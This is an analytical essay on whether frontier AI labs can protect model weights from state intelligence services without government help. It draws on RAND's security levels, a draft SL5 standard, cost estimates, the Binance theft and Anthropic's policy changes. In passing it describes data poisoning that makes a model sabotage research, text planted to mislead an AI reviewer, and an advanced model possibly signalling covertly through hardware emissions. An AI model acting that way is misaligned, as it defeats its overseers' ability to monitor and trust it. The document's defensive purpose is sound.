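# Whether frontier AI companies can secure their models against nation-states without government involvement

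## What security against a nation-state means

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The file is worth stealing because anyone with a copy can run the model without its owner's permission or controls. Labs have most reason to fear theft by the intelligence services of powerful states, which have more people, money and patience than any criminal group. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether a company can keep such a service out on its own or needs its government's help. Much of the debate starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American nonprofit research organization. RAND graded attackers and defenses on matching five-level scales and judged the highest level of defense out of reach for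 now.

### What a thief gains

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights because many employees know it and a single engineer could memorize it.

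Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while stolen know-how about training helps only a thief who has the computers, data and engineers to act on it. A thief with the weights can run the model, or adapt it to other uses, without doing any research.

Someone who cannot get a model's weights can still imitate the model by sending it large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. According to a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, often through resellers and proxies that hid who was asking. This involved no theft of weights, and a lab that protected its weights perfectly would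 face the same problem. The remedies, such as monitoring accounts and limiting queries, have little to do with the measures that protect weights.

### Grading attackers and defenses

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 by the count in its report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six were national security officials who specialize in information security, and the rest came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. From the interviews and a literature search, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the model weights, ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 on how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with it in a single operation, usually against an average tech company with ordinary defenses. Eight of the 38 got the minimum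 score for every attacker below the level of a state and a higher score for states, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

The scores then helped place each protective measure at the lowest level whose matching attacker had some real chance of carrying out the attack that the measure blocks.

The scores summarize expert opinion rather than measurements. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and they disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Outsiders have little to check the scores against. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

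The grades of attacker are called operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. The three lowest grades cover amateurs, professional opportunists, and crime syndicates together with disloyal insiders. States enter at OC4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which for the top two grades come to this:

| | OC4 and SL4 | OC5 and SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
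| Attacker | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions |
| People | About 100, experienced in a variety of relevant professions | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art |
| Time | A year | Years |
| Budget for the operation | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 billion |
| State backing | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | The same, plus infrastructure and access developed over decades |
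| How often | More than 100 times a year for each of the top nations | A handful of operations |
| Security level | "can likely thwart most" OC4 operations | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations |

The wording of the security level definitions weakens toward the top, from "likely" to "plausibly". A system could meet the SL5 definition and still lose its weights to some top-priority operation, though commentators often call SL5 "nation-state-proof". The analysis also mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. RAND notes that a company has a significantly harder task if its own government is willing to act against it on home soil.

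The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. One OC5 operation at the top of its budget range would use more than a quarter of that sum, which helps explain why even the strongest states run so few.

For each level, RAND also lists the minimum security measures it would expect a system to have. At SL4, the weights sit on separate, guarded machines with a few managed connections to the outside. Hardware limits how much data can leave over those connections, for example to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. At SL5, the weights are air-gapped, with no network connection to the outside. The exception is copies that serve users, which would sit inside sealed, tamper-proof devices that can answer queries but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI models.

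The number of independent security layers rises from four at SL4 to eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, they treat the whole system as having failed. This much redundancy makes sense against an attacker who keeps a stock of software flaws unknown to defenders.

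Implementing every measure on RAND's list does not prove that a company has reached the level. Reaching a level means that certain attackers would fail to steal the weights, and a single forgotten copy on a badly guarded server would let them succeed whatever else the company had done. RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Companies have used this distinction between a level and its measures. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), adopts the goals and principles of the levels but expressly leaves out the concrete measures. Outsiders can learn from such a framework which attackers the company hopes to stop, but not how it plans to stop them.

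### Is SL5 possible?

RAND makes two separate claims about SL5. The first is that achieving it "is currently not possible", because several of the listed measures, such as the sealed devices, did not exist yet. RAND had left out anything that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so this was an engineering gap, which companies can close. The second is that realizing all the SL5 measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". This claim is about who holds certain skills and information, which better products alone would not change.

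The study offers less argument for its sentence about assistance than one might expect, because it placed government action outside its scope and did not separately analyze what a state would have to supply. The benchmark does hint at what help might involve. It suggests that the national security community could vouch for hardware and software suppliers, and it asks for counterintelligence support for key staff. It also calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, but says that government accreditation "is not necessary". Writing two years later about training know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less certain that help is needed, but they include level 4 as well as level 5, saying that protection at both levels "might" require support from the national security community.

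RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but had no common view of the top levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to keep out every attacker, including states. Others held that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If SL3 is enough, labs need no special help, and if nothing works against OC5, government help would not protect them from it.

In the 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts disagreed about shielded rooms and similar physical measures, partly along professional lines. Some from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether these measures were necessary or worth the cost, while most with an intelligence background considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts know state operations best, but taking such operations seriously is also part of their job.

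Skeptics who think that nobody can reach SL5 point first to states' own security failures. RAND's list of breached organizations includes several US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear program, all of which had invested heavily in security. Weights are also harder to guard than most secrets because a lab uses them all day. It has to load them into chips in many data centers, serve customers over the internet, and let researchers experiment on them, and each place where the weights are used is another place to steal them. The skeptics add that measures strict enough to change this would cripple the business, so companies will adopt some weaker substitute and treat it as equivalent. Even Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who criticizes this pessimism, concedes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the gradual steps companies are taking will not stop sophisticated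 states from stealing the very powerful systems he expects soon.

The usual reply is that imperfect security can still be worth having. A lab that moves from SL3 to SL4 blocks most of the operations that a leading state can mount more than a hundred times a year, leaving mainly those it can mount only a handful of times. The attacker may have to raise its budget from $10 million toward $1 billion and spend several years on the work instead of one. That delay is useful when models become outdated quickly, and it also gives the lab and its government time they could use to prepare for misuse of the stolen copy.

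However, RAND points out that once a state has built its tools, it pays far less than the full cost for each additional operation. The argument from cost and delay still does not depend on anyone reaching SL5. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team agrees that the labs are behind but calls the problem "quite solvable".

### Five kinds of government involvement

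"Without government involvement" can mean at least five things, and they ask very different amounts of a company and of a state.

- A government can give advice and set standards. NSA, CISA and FBI did this when they recommended defenses against distillation.
- It can provide services that only a state can provide, such as warning a lab, on the basis of secret intelligence, that a foreign service has approached one of its employees.
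- It can pay, for instance by funding the development of the sealed devices on the SL5 list.
- It can put legal requirements on all firms, such as a law that every frontier lab must meet a given security level. Most risk management by AI developers remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*.
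- It can host or control the work itself, for example by keeping the weights in a state facility and deciding who may enter.

If advice and standards count as government involvement, companies already cannot secure their models without it. RAND's benchmark for SL3, which is meant to protect against criminals and insiders, includes controls written by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Few people would call a company dependent on the state because it follows a published standard, so the dispute is about the other four forms of involvement. "Assistance from the national security community" most naturally means services and advice, and does not imply that a state must own the data center.

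### The argument that labs need the state

The case that labs cannot manage alone has four premises:

1. The most capable states will make frontier models a top-priority target.
2. Only SL5 would stop them.
3. Some SL5 measures can come only from a state.
4. The other SL5 measures cost more than a company with rivals will pay alone.

Given the premises about attackers, labs need government involvement if some security measures can come only from a state or if the measures cost too much for labs to cover alone. In the first case, they need the state's services. In the second, they need public money or a law that puts the same burden on their competitors.

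The main reason to expect top-priority attacks is states' incentives. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force, considers a lab that is close to automating AI research. A model that can do such research could improve its own successors, so rival states would have strong reasons to acquire it or keep others from having it.

The distillation campaigns are firmer evidence of demand, since NSA, CISA and FBI judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of them. But companies ran the campaigns, so they do not show that a state would use one of its few OC5 operations on a lab. Distillation also weakens the motive for theft because it takes fewer resources. Once a lab keeps its best model for internal research, theft becomes more attractive than distillation because outsiders cannot query the model.

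A billion dollars is several times what GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train. A state with enough chips and engineers to build its own equivalent would have had little reason to spend that much on stealing either one, but a state that could not build one at any price would have had more reason to.

The claim that states will give frontier models top priority is a forecast that past cases cannot settle. RAND cites two leaks of leading models, from Meta and Mistral. Neither was a state operation, but RAND's interviewees said that most top-tier state operations stay secret. The claim is doubtful for an ordinary commercial model and much more convincing for one that could do AI research on its own.

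It is close to true by definition that only SL5 would stop such an attack, because SL5 means whatever stops most OC5 operations. Experts disagree about whether the measures on the SL5 list would do so, and whether those on the SL4 list might be enough. Not all developers aim for SL5. The framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends SL4 at its first threshold for the automation of AI research, while Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 for the same general capability.

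A state will also use the easiest operation that works, which may be far below OC5. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), a team called Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal code repository and then reported the flaws to the company. This was access to code rather than weights, but the team was not an intelligence service. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* recalls that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed details of its AI designs, and that a former Google employee faced charges in 2024 over stolen AI trade secrets. At the time of the talk *Security*, some labs still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own laptops, which RAND's benchmark rules out as early as SL2. A lab with gaps like these has a good deal to fix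 before the lack of a government partner becomes the main obstacle.

The Hacktron case also raises doubt about the scale itself. Operational capacities are measured in people and dollars, but the team also had help from Anthropic's model Claude. Bengio and colleagues, citing analyses by AI companies, report that state-associated groups use AI tools in their cyber operations too. RAND's scores described what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. Ten skilled people with good AI tools may now be able to carry out attacks that were scored as feasible only for states, and a thousand such people may be able to do more than the SL5 benchmark accounts for.

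## Which protections a company can build and which only a state can supply

A concrete design makes it easier to judge whether some SL5 measures can come only from a state. The obvious one is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1, from March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025 and wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The aim is to give labs an option they could activate within six months of choosing to. The first draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves out many ordinary controls that SL5 would also need.

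The SL5 Task Force's technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier labs, government security specialists and data center operators. The standard's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though the people thanked do not necessarily endorse the standard. Its June 2026 web edition is still version 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, 2026).

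The design is still a plan. The Task Force is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training program MATS. The Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that housed the project, predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the current path, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

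### A design modeled on intelligence facilities

Under the draft, a lab does its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network can span several sites joined by encrypted links.

Within this network, the weights stay in weight enclaves. An enclave is an isolated part of the network, inside one building, that holds only the systems that must read the weights, such as those that train or run the model. Researchers work outside the enclave and send requests in. Enclaves are not allowed to share a network connection, so a lab must carry weights between buildings on encrypted drives. This could make it infeasible to train one model across several data centers, because they normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training.

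Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how many bytes can leave per second, in case an intruder gets past every other defense undetected. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a figure. If, for illustration, the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 kilobytes per second, a thief would need about 6.3 years to get all of them out. RAND's SL4 example, 5 percent of the weights per year, is stricter. For the same model, it would limit the thief to about 3 kilobytes per second, and the theft would take 20 years.

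A token of text is roughly 4 bytes, so a limit of 10 kilobytes per second lets out 2,500 tokens per second, or 216 million per day. That is plenty for researchers who read the results, but it may be tight for a lab that runs thousands of AI agents. The lab can save bandwidth by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. It can also have the model send out only a plan for an experiment and use weaker models outside the enclave to carry it out.

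A public service that produces a million tokens per second sends out about 4 megabytes per second, enough to transfer 2 terabytes of weights in about 6 days. This is the worst case, in which the thief controls every outgoing byte, and customers would notice if their answers turned into noise. But a thief who hid the weights in just 1 percent of the traffic would need only about 19 months. The paper acknowledges that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, so the design suits internal research far better than mass public service. A lab could keep its newest model inside and serve older ones from ordinary data centers, but the older ones would not have SL5 protection.

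An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers cannot try out commands there interactively. A thief might still leak data by combining approved operations that are harmless on their own. Two ways to prevent this have been proposed, but it is not yet known whether either is practical for normal AI work.

The buildings follow an applicable subset of the US rules for SCIFs (facilities approved for the most sensitive intelligence), which are set out mainly in a directive called ICD 705. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals, and a listener nearby can sometimes reconstruct data from them. The lab therefore shields the rooms and puts the machines that process the weights into shielded racks,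 which cut the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels). The lab also shields its hardware because an advanced AI model could conceivably communicate in secret by varying the hardware's emissions.

The AI chips use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip that is processing it, so even someone who controls the rest of the computer should be unable to read the weights. Only staff in the highest of five trust tiers may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need two people's approval.

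A company can build or buy most of this without asking a government for anything. The construction rules and the federal security controls the draft builds on are public.

### Where the private substitutes fall short

In four places, the authors use a private substitute for something that the US government already has.

| Government version | What a lab can do alone | What the lab's version lacks | Would a government contract be enough? |
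| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background investigations and clearances | A long disclosure form modeled on the government's, checks of lawful private sources, and interviews for the most sensitive jobs | Government records and legal powers to investigate | Only partly |
| Network encryptors with the NSA's "Type 1" certificate | Two commercial encryptors in a row, from different makers, each with a lower federal certificate | The NSA's higher standard | Probably, since contractors have access to them |
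| Trusted Foundry, a program of vetted chip suppliers | Lists of qualified suppliers, plus inspection and testing of parts | Access to the vetted suppliers | Yes for access, but it would help with only some components |
| Accreditation of secure facilities | The company's own security chief certifies the building | An independent judge | Probably for rooms where classified work takes place; unclear for the rest |

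Vetting is the most serious of these gaps. Any employer can discover a criminal record or an invented degree, but a candidate's link to a foreign intelligence service may appear only in government files. The private system partly compensates with continuous monitoring and repeated checks, every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues write that private vetting "is inherently limited" and leave open whether it can be enough for SL5.

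The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, part of the later web edition, offers labs two routes. A formal government partnership "provides the strongest assurance" but may depend on new legal authority. A private system needs no government participation, though the Task Force thinks it would benefit greatly if the government shared information.

A classified contract would probably not solve the problem of vetting staff. In the United States, a contractor's employees can get clearances only if their work requires access to classified information, and a commercial lab's weights are not classified. Foreign citizens, whom the labs employ in large numbers, generally cannot get a full clearance. Officials might help more by checking names that a lab sends them. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists "assisting with personnel vetting"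 among the kinds of help for willing AI companies. Clearances can also fail to stop spies, as with Aldrich Ames, who held one during the nine years he spied for Moscow from inside the CIA.

The other three gaps look less decisive. Encryptors between sites matter only to a lab with more than one site on the protected network. The paper leaves open whether the commercial ones are good enough, and whether any long-distance link can be safe from a top state. If none can, the lab would have to carry drives by hand, which needs no help from the NSA. The Trusted Foundry program would probably do little for the AI chips themselves, since the most advanced ones come from a few commercial factories.

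Accreditation is harder to assess. A security chief who certifies the company's own building may be under pressure from colleagues who want to start using it. An outside assessor hired by the company would be more independent but might not know foreign spies' latest methods. The value of self-certification is an open question, though RAND's 2024 benchmark did not require government accreditation.

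Companies also have no real substitute for a state's warnings based on secret intelligence, or for deterrence, meaning a credible threat to punish a state that steals models. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important priority and better sharing of threat information as the second. The paper also recommends that governments share classified intelligence with labs. Some of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to labs, which gives them a stake in the paper's proposals on testing and auditing, but a less obvious one in deterrence or intelligence sharing.

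The claim that only a state can supply some SL5 measures is therefore strongest for deterrence, secret warnings and vetting against government records. Labs have substitutes for encryptors, trusted suppliers and accreditation, but it is unclear whether they are good enough.

### Problems that a government partner would not solve

Some of the missing protections do not exist in government either. Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before they finalize it for manufacturing, and this takes years. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, whereas SL5 would require the AI chips to do this themselves. The makers' security claims also exclude physical tampering with the chip.

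Labs have some influence over chip security as customers. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that Nvidia began researching confidential computing for its AI chips around 2019 because one customer asked for it. Google's AI chips still did not support the feature in late 2025. *Confidential Inference Systems*, by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, describes a fallback that connects such chips to a protected area on the main processor. A government could also request the feature or fund its development, but it would have to wait through the same chip design cycle.

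Detecting poisoned data reliably is still a research problem. A lab has to bring in text, code and other data from outside, and an attacker can plant material in it that makes a model misbehave later, for example by sabotaging research or weakening the code it writes. The draft requires labs to hold all outside data in a separate area, scan it automatically and have people review anything suspicious. It acknowledges that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. A state could warn a lab about a particular campaign, but nothing public suggests that any government has a reliable detector to share.

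### Ideas that people carry in their heads

A limit on outgoing data protects large files but does little to protect the know-how behind a model. A one-page description of a new training method takes up about 3 kilobytes, which could be sent in a third of a second under the limit of 10 kilobytes per second. An employee who remembers the method can pass it on without using the network.

For a 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal what they call algorithmic insights. Six of these methods, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation and approaching former employees, were not in RAND's earlier work on model weights. The experts considered human spying the most serious category. Workshop participants pointed out that even the attention mechanism, the idea at the core of today's language models, is compact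 enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

The main defense is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest level, nobody works across two of the most sensitive areas, and staff work on the protected insights only at approved sites. They also face travel restrictions and may live on site. Such rules are hard on researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

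The study lists government-cleared staff "or an equivalent verification process" at its top security level, so it does not rule out a private solution. But protecting know-how depends on trustworthy people even more than protecting weights does, and vetting people is what companies are least able to do without the government. A lab that can protect its weights on its own might still need government help to protect its methods.

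### The Binance theft as a test

In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. The case is a useful test of private defenses because Binance had the money and an obvious reason to invest in security.

Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives a timeline based on Binance's account of the attack. In June, an employee on the team that manages the exchange's wallets downloaded a tampered tool. Binance later replaced the computer and changed the credentials. In September, a second engineer interviewed for a fake job, met the supposed chief executive by video, and downloaded malicious code. On October 20, the attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine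 days later, they emptied internet-connected wallets, moving one large batch of currency in four minutes.

Better background checks might not have prevented this, since Binance says the engineers were victims, not spies. The SL5 design addresses the weaknesses more directly. Its air gap would have cut the route from an engineer's laptop to the valuable systems, and its enclave would have blocked unsigned code. The internal AI tool also fits a warning by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that assistants with broad access can give users information they should not see. A company can fix all of these weaknesses without a state's help.

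Government help did matter after the theft. The Justice Department obtained court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the stolen currency, according to *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). This kind of help would be much less useful to an AI lab, because authorities can freeze stolen currency before the thief spends it but cannot freeze every copy of a stolen file.

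One case is not enough to tell how often private defenses fail. Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but outsiders do not know how serious those were. Its loss also does not show that an air-gapped lab would fail, because Binance was not trying to meet SL5 and an exchange has to keep some of its money online. It is also unclear from this case whether a closer relationship with the government would have stopped the attack.

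But frontier labs have similar weak points. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to an outside contractor. The paper puts the labs' security at roughly SL3. The group gained access to the model, which is different from copying its weights.

### Does AI help the defenders more?

By 2026, AI systems had become very good at finding software flaws, which could change how much a company can do alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *The AI Security Landscape* that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also solved a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute. These results do not show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because attackers can break in using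 the same skill that helps defenders find flaws first.

Labs have some advantages over attackers. A lab can scan its own source code before using it, while an outsider often has to work without the code, and it has its newest model before anyone else does. The SL5 design strengthens these advantages because an enclave runs only a small amount of approved software, and AI tools could plausibly check all of it in depth. Such checks once required a large team of rare specialists, which is part of why companies looked to intelligence agencies for help.

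But finding a flaw only helps a defender who can fix it. A lab cannot redesign a supplier's chip and may wait a long time for someone else's software update, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Attackers can also plant text or code that misleads an AI reviewer, a risk that Thiergart and colleagues include in their threat model. In the Binance case, the attackers used the company's own AI tool against it.

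On this evidence, AI probably favors the defender in a small, closed system whose owner can inspect and change everything, but it may favor the attacker in a typical company network, with its thousands of programs and outside suppliers. AI does not give a lab access to government records on job candidates, and it may make a fake recruiter more convincing.

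## What it costs and whether a company would pay alone

Even if a lab could build the SL5 design itself, it might decide that the price is too high. It would have to pay for construction, special hardware and staff, and it would also lose money through slower research, restricted public service and delay. A total for SL4 or SL5 is hard to find. Anthropic has built a prototype of a highly secured research environment to test the effect on productivity, but its public summary includes no cost figures. Figures for ordinary AI data centers still show which costs are likely to be large.

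### Construction and hardware

Most of the money in an AI data center goes into chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which computing hardware takes $30 billion. The other $14 billion covers the building, land, construction labor, and electrical and cooling equipment. As an illustration, if SL5 raised all of these other costs by 20 percent, a 1-gigawatt site would cost an extra $2.8 billion, or about 6 percent more. Shielded walls and secure entrances affect only part of the $14 billion, so their cost could rise by much more than 20 percent without adding more than about 6 percent to the total.

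In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a 1-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year. Spread over the life of the building, the extra $2.8 billion adds roughly $360 million a year, or 4 percent. Uncertainty about how long the chips last affects the estimate far more. If they last only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion.

Special hardware is harder to price. The cost of shielded racks grows with the number of chips. If chip makers charged more for the security features that SL5 needs, each 1 percent added to the hardware bill would cost $300 million per gigawatt.

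### Delay

A late opening can easily cost more than the extra construction. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data center one year late costs the owner $543 million, more than 5 percent of the center's total value over a 12-year life. In the same model, a doubling of electricity prices would cost less than the delay.

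The largest AI sites are about ten times bigger than the one in the model. If losses grow in proportion to size, they look like this:

| Opening late by | 100 megawatts (Carnegie model) | 1 gigawatt (scaled up tenfold) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | $178 million | $1.8 billion |
| 6 months | $353 million | $3.5 billion |
| 1 year | $543 million | $5.4 billion |
| 18 months | $877 million | $8.8 billion |

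The scaling is rough because big sites open in stages, and a problem in one building need not delay the others. The table also doesn't show how many months SL5 would add, but a six-month delay would cost more than the 20 percent rise in construction costs.

A 100-megawatt site at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.4 billion a year. The modeled loss from a year's delay is much smaller than that because the owner still gets most of the revenue, only later. The chips also tend to arrive near the end of construction, so a delay before then ties up less money.

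Closing a finished site to rebuild it would be far worse, because the chips would age unused. At the same rate, a 1-gigawatt site idle for six months would lose about $12 billion in revenue.

### Slower research and less public service

Some of the largest costs may fall outside the construction budget. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said that copying the extreme division of information in secret government programs would bring labs "prohibitive productivity costs." She also thought it would be very hard to get top engineers to move to remote data centers. Habits are another obstacle. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, gossip about confidential company information is a pastime in the AI industry, and the culture of a company that did not put security first from the start will be slow to change.

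A lab whose research ran 20 percent slower would need 15 months to do what a rival does in 12. The ban on network links between weight enclaves could also slow training. Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative workaround, in which sites train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical drives.

Serving the public is also difficult. In 2025, Thiergart listed it as an open question whether a lab could serve its models at all under SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could build SL5 centers that only run finished models today, using proven technology that includes devices that let data flow in only one direction. In 2024, RAND had judged that SL5 was not yet possible. However, the new design allows only limited connections and fixed software, so it would not suit a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. RAND instead recommends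 it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Lost sales may matter less by the time a lab needs SL5. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs close to automating AI research to get more of their value from using models internally and less from selling access, in which case slower research would hurt those labs more.

### How far the labs have got

Labs keep the details of their defenses secret, so outsiders can only estimate their security levels. Thiergart's personal estimate in May 2025 was that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4, while some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* later estimated roughly SL3, which is consistent with her view. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that the data centers now being built are not on track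 to withstand advanced state attacks.

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. There is also no public sign that the outsiders in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic copied weights. This is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because most top-tier state operations stay secret. But without a past loss to point to, a security team will find it harder to win a budget of billions.

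### Anthropic's change of policy

The best public evidence on whether a company will pay for protection against states comes from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and committed to pause development if it could not put the next set in place in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

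In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which apply to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. That month, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the only insiders the standard didn't cover were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most skilled employees working for a foreign state. After the change, it didn't cover any sophisticated or state-compromised insiders.

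Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains in its changelog why ASL-3 does not cover the few employees who could steal the weights. The weapons danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a trick that disables the safeguards than through theft. Those employees therefore add little to the risk. The argument is reasonable for amateur weapon makers, but it leaves ASL-3 without coverage of one of the main ways for a state to get the weights, which is to recruit someone who already has access.

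Anthropic's ASL-4 was supposed to bring protection against states. Its security standard corresponded to RAND's SL4, though Anthropic never defined it clearly. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy moved SL4 to a list of recommendations for the whole industry and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections. It now recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for any developer whose models can automate AI research. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to complete some experimental security projects and monitor its internal development closely.

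Anthropic (2026) gave cost as one of its reasons. It had introduced ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost, but thought the higher levels might be impossible without collective action. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought the political climate had turned against regulation. It rejected defining ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily.

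Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw no plausible way to withstand state attackers within about two years except to pause, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either on its own. He also thought the old policy distorted judgment, because concluding that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger enormous costs for the company. In his view, companies get more security work done when their goals are ambitious but achievable than when nobody expects to meet them.

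In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, criticize the change and partly defend it. They were initially rather negative. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, and that it could at least have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its security goals.

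In Anthropic's defense, they accept that the collective-action problem is real and prefer honesty to a commitment the company would not keep. A footnote to the old commitment also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. So Anthropic never promised in writing to reach SL4 whatever its rivals did, although many people thought it had.

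### What Anthropic did instead

The new policy came with a public roadmap that included "moonshot" projects to explore unusually strong security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists the original candidates, including a pilot program for continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs. In April 2026, Anthropic chose two others. One was a small mock-up of research under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. The other was a way to prove that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an attacker had swapped or altered the model but would not stop theft.

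The first stage of the mock-up was due in May. Anthropic postponed it to September 30 to focus on general security improvements, and said that after early discussions it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October, it reported that it had "broadly achieved" both goals. It had built environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, listed the controls it would need, and begun to introduce them. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had set aside the matching physical security in favor of other work.

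So Anthropic spent money preparing for state attackers without any legal obligation to, and it went further than its doubts in May suggested it would. But it twice prioritized other work that needed the same people. Outsiders have only the company's own account of the results, and Anthropic may not be typical, since it talks so much about safety.

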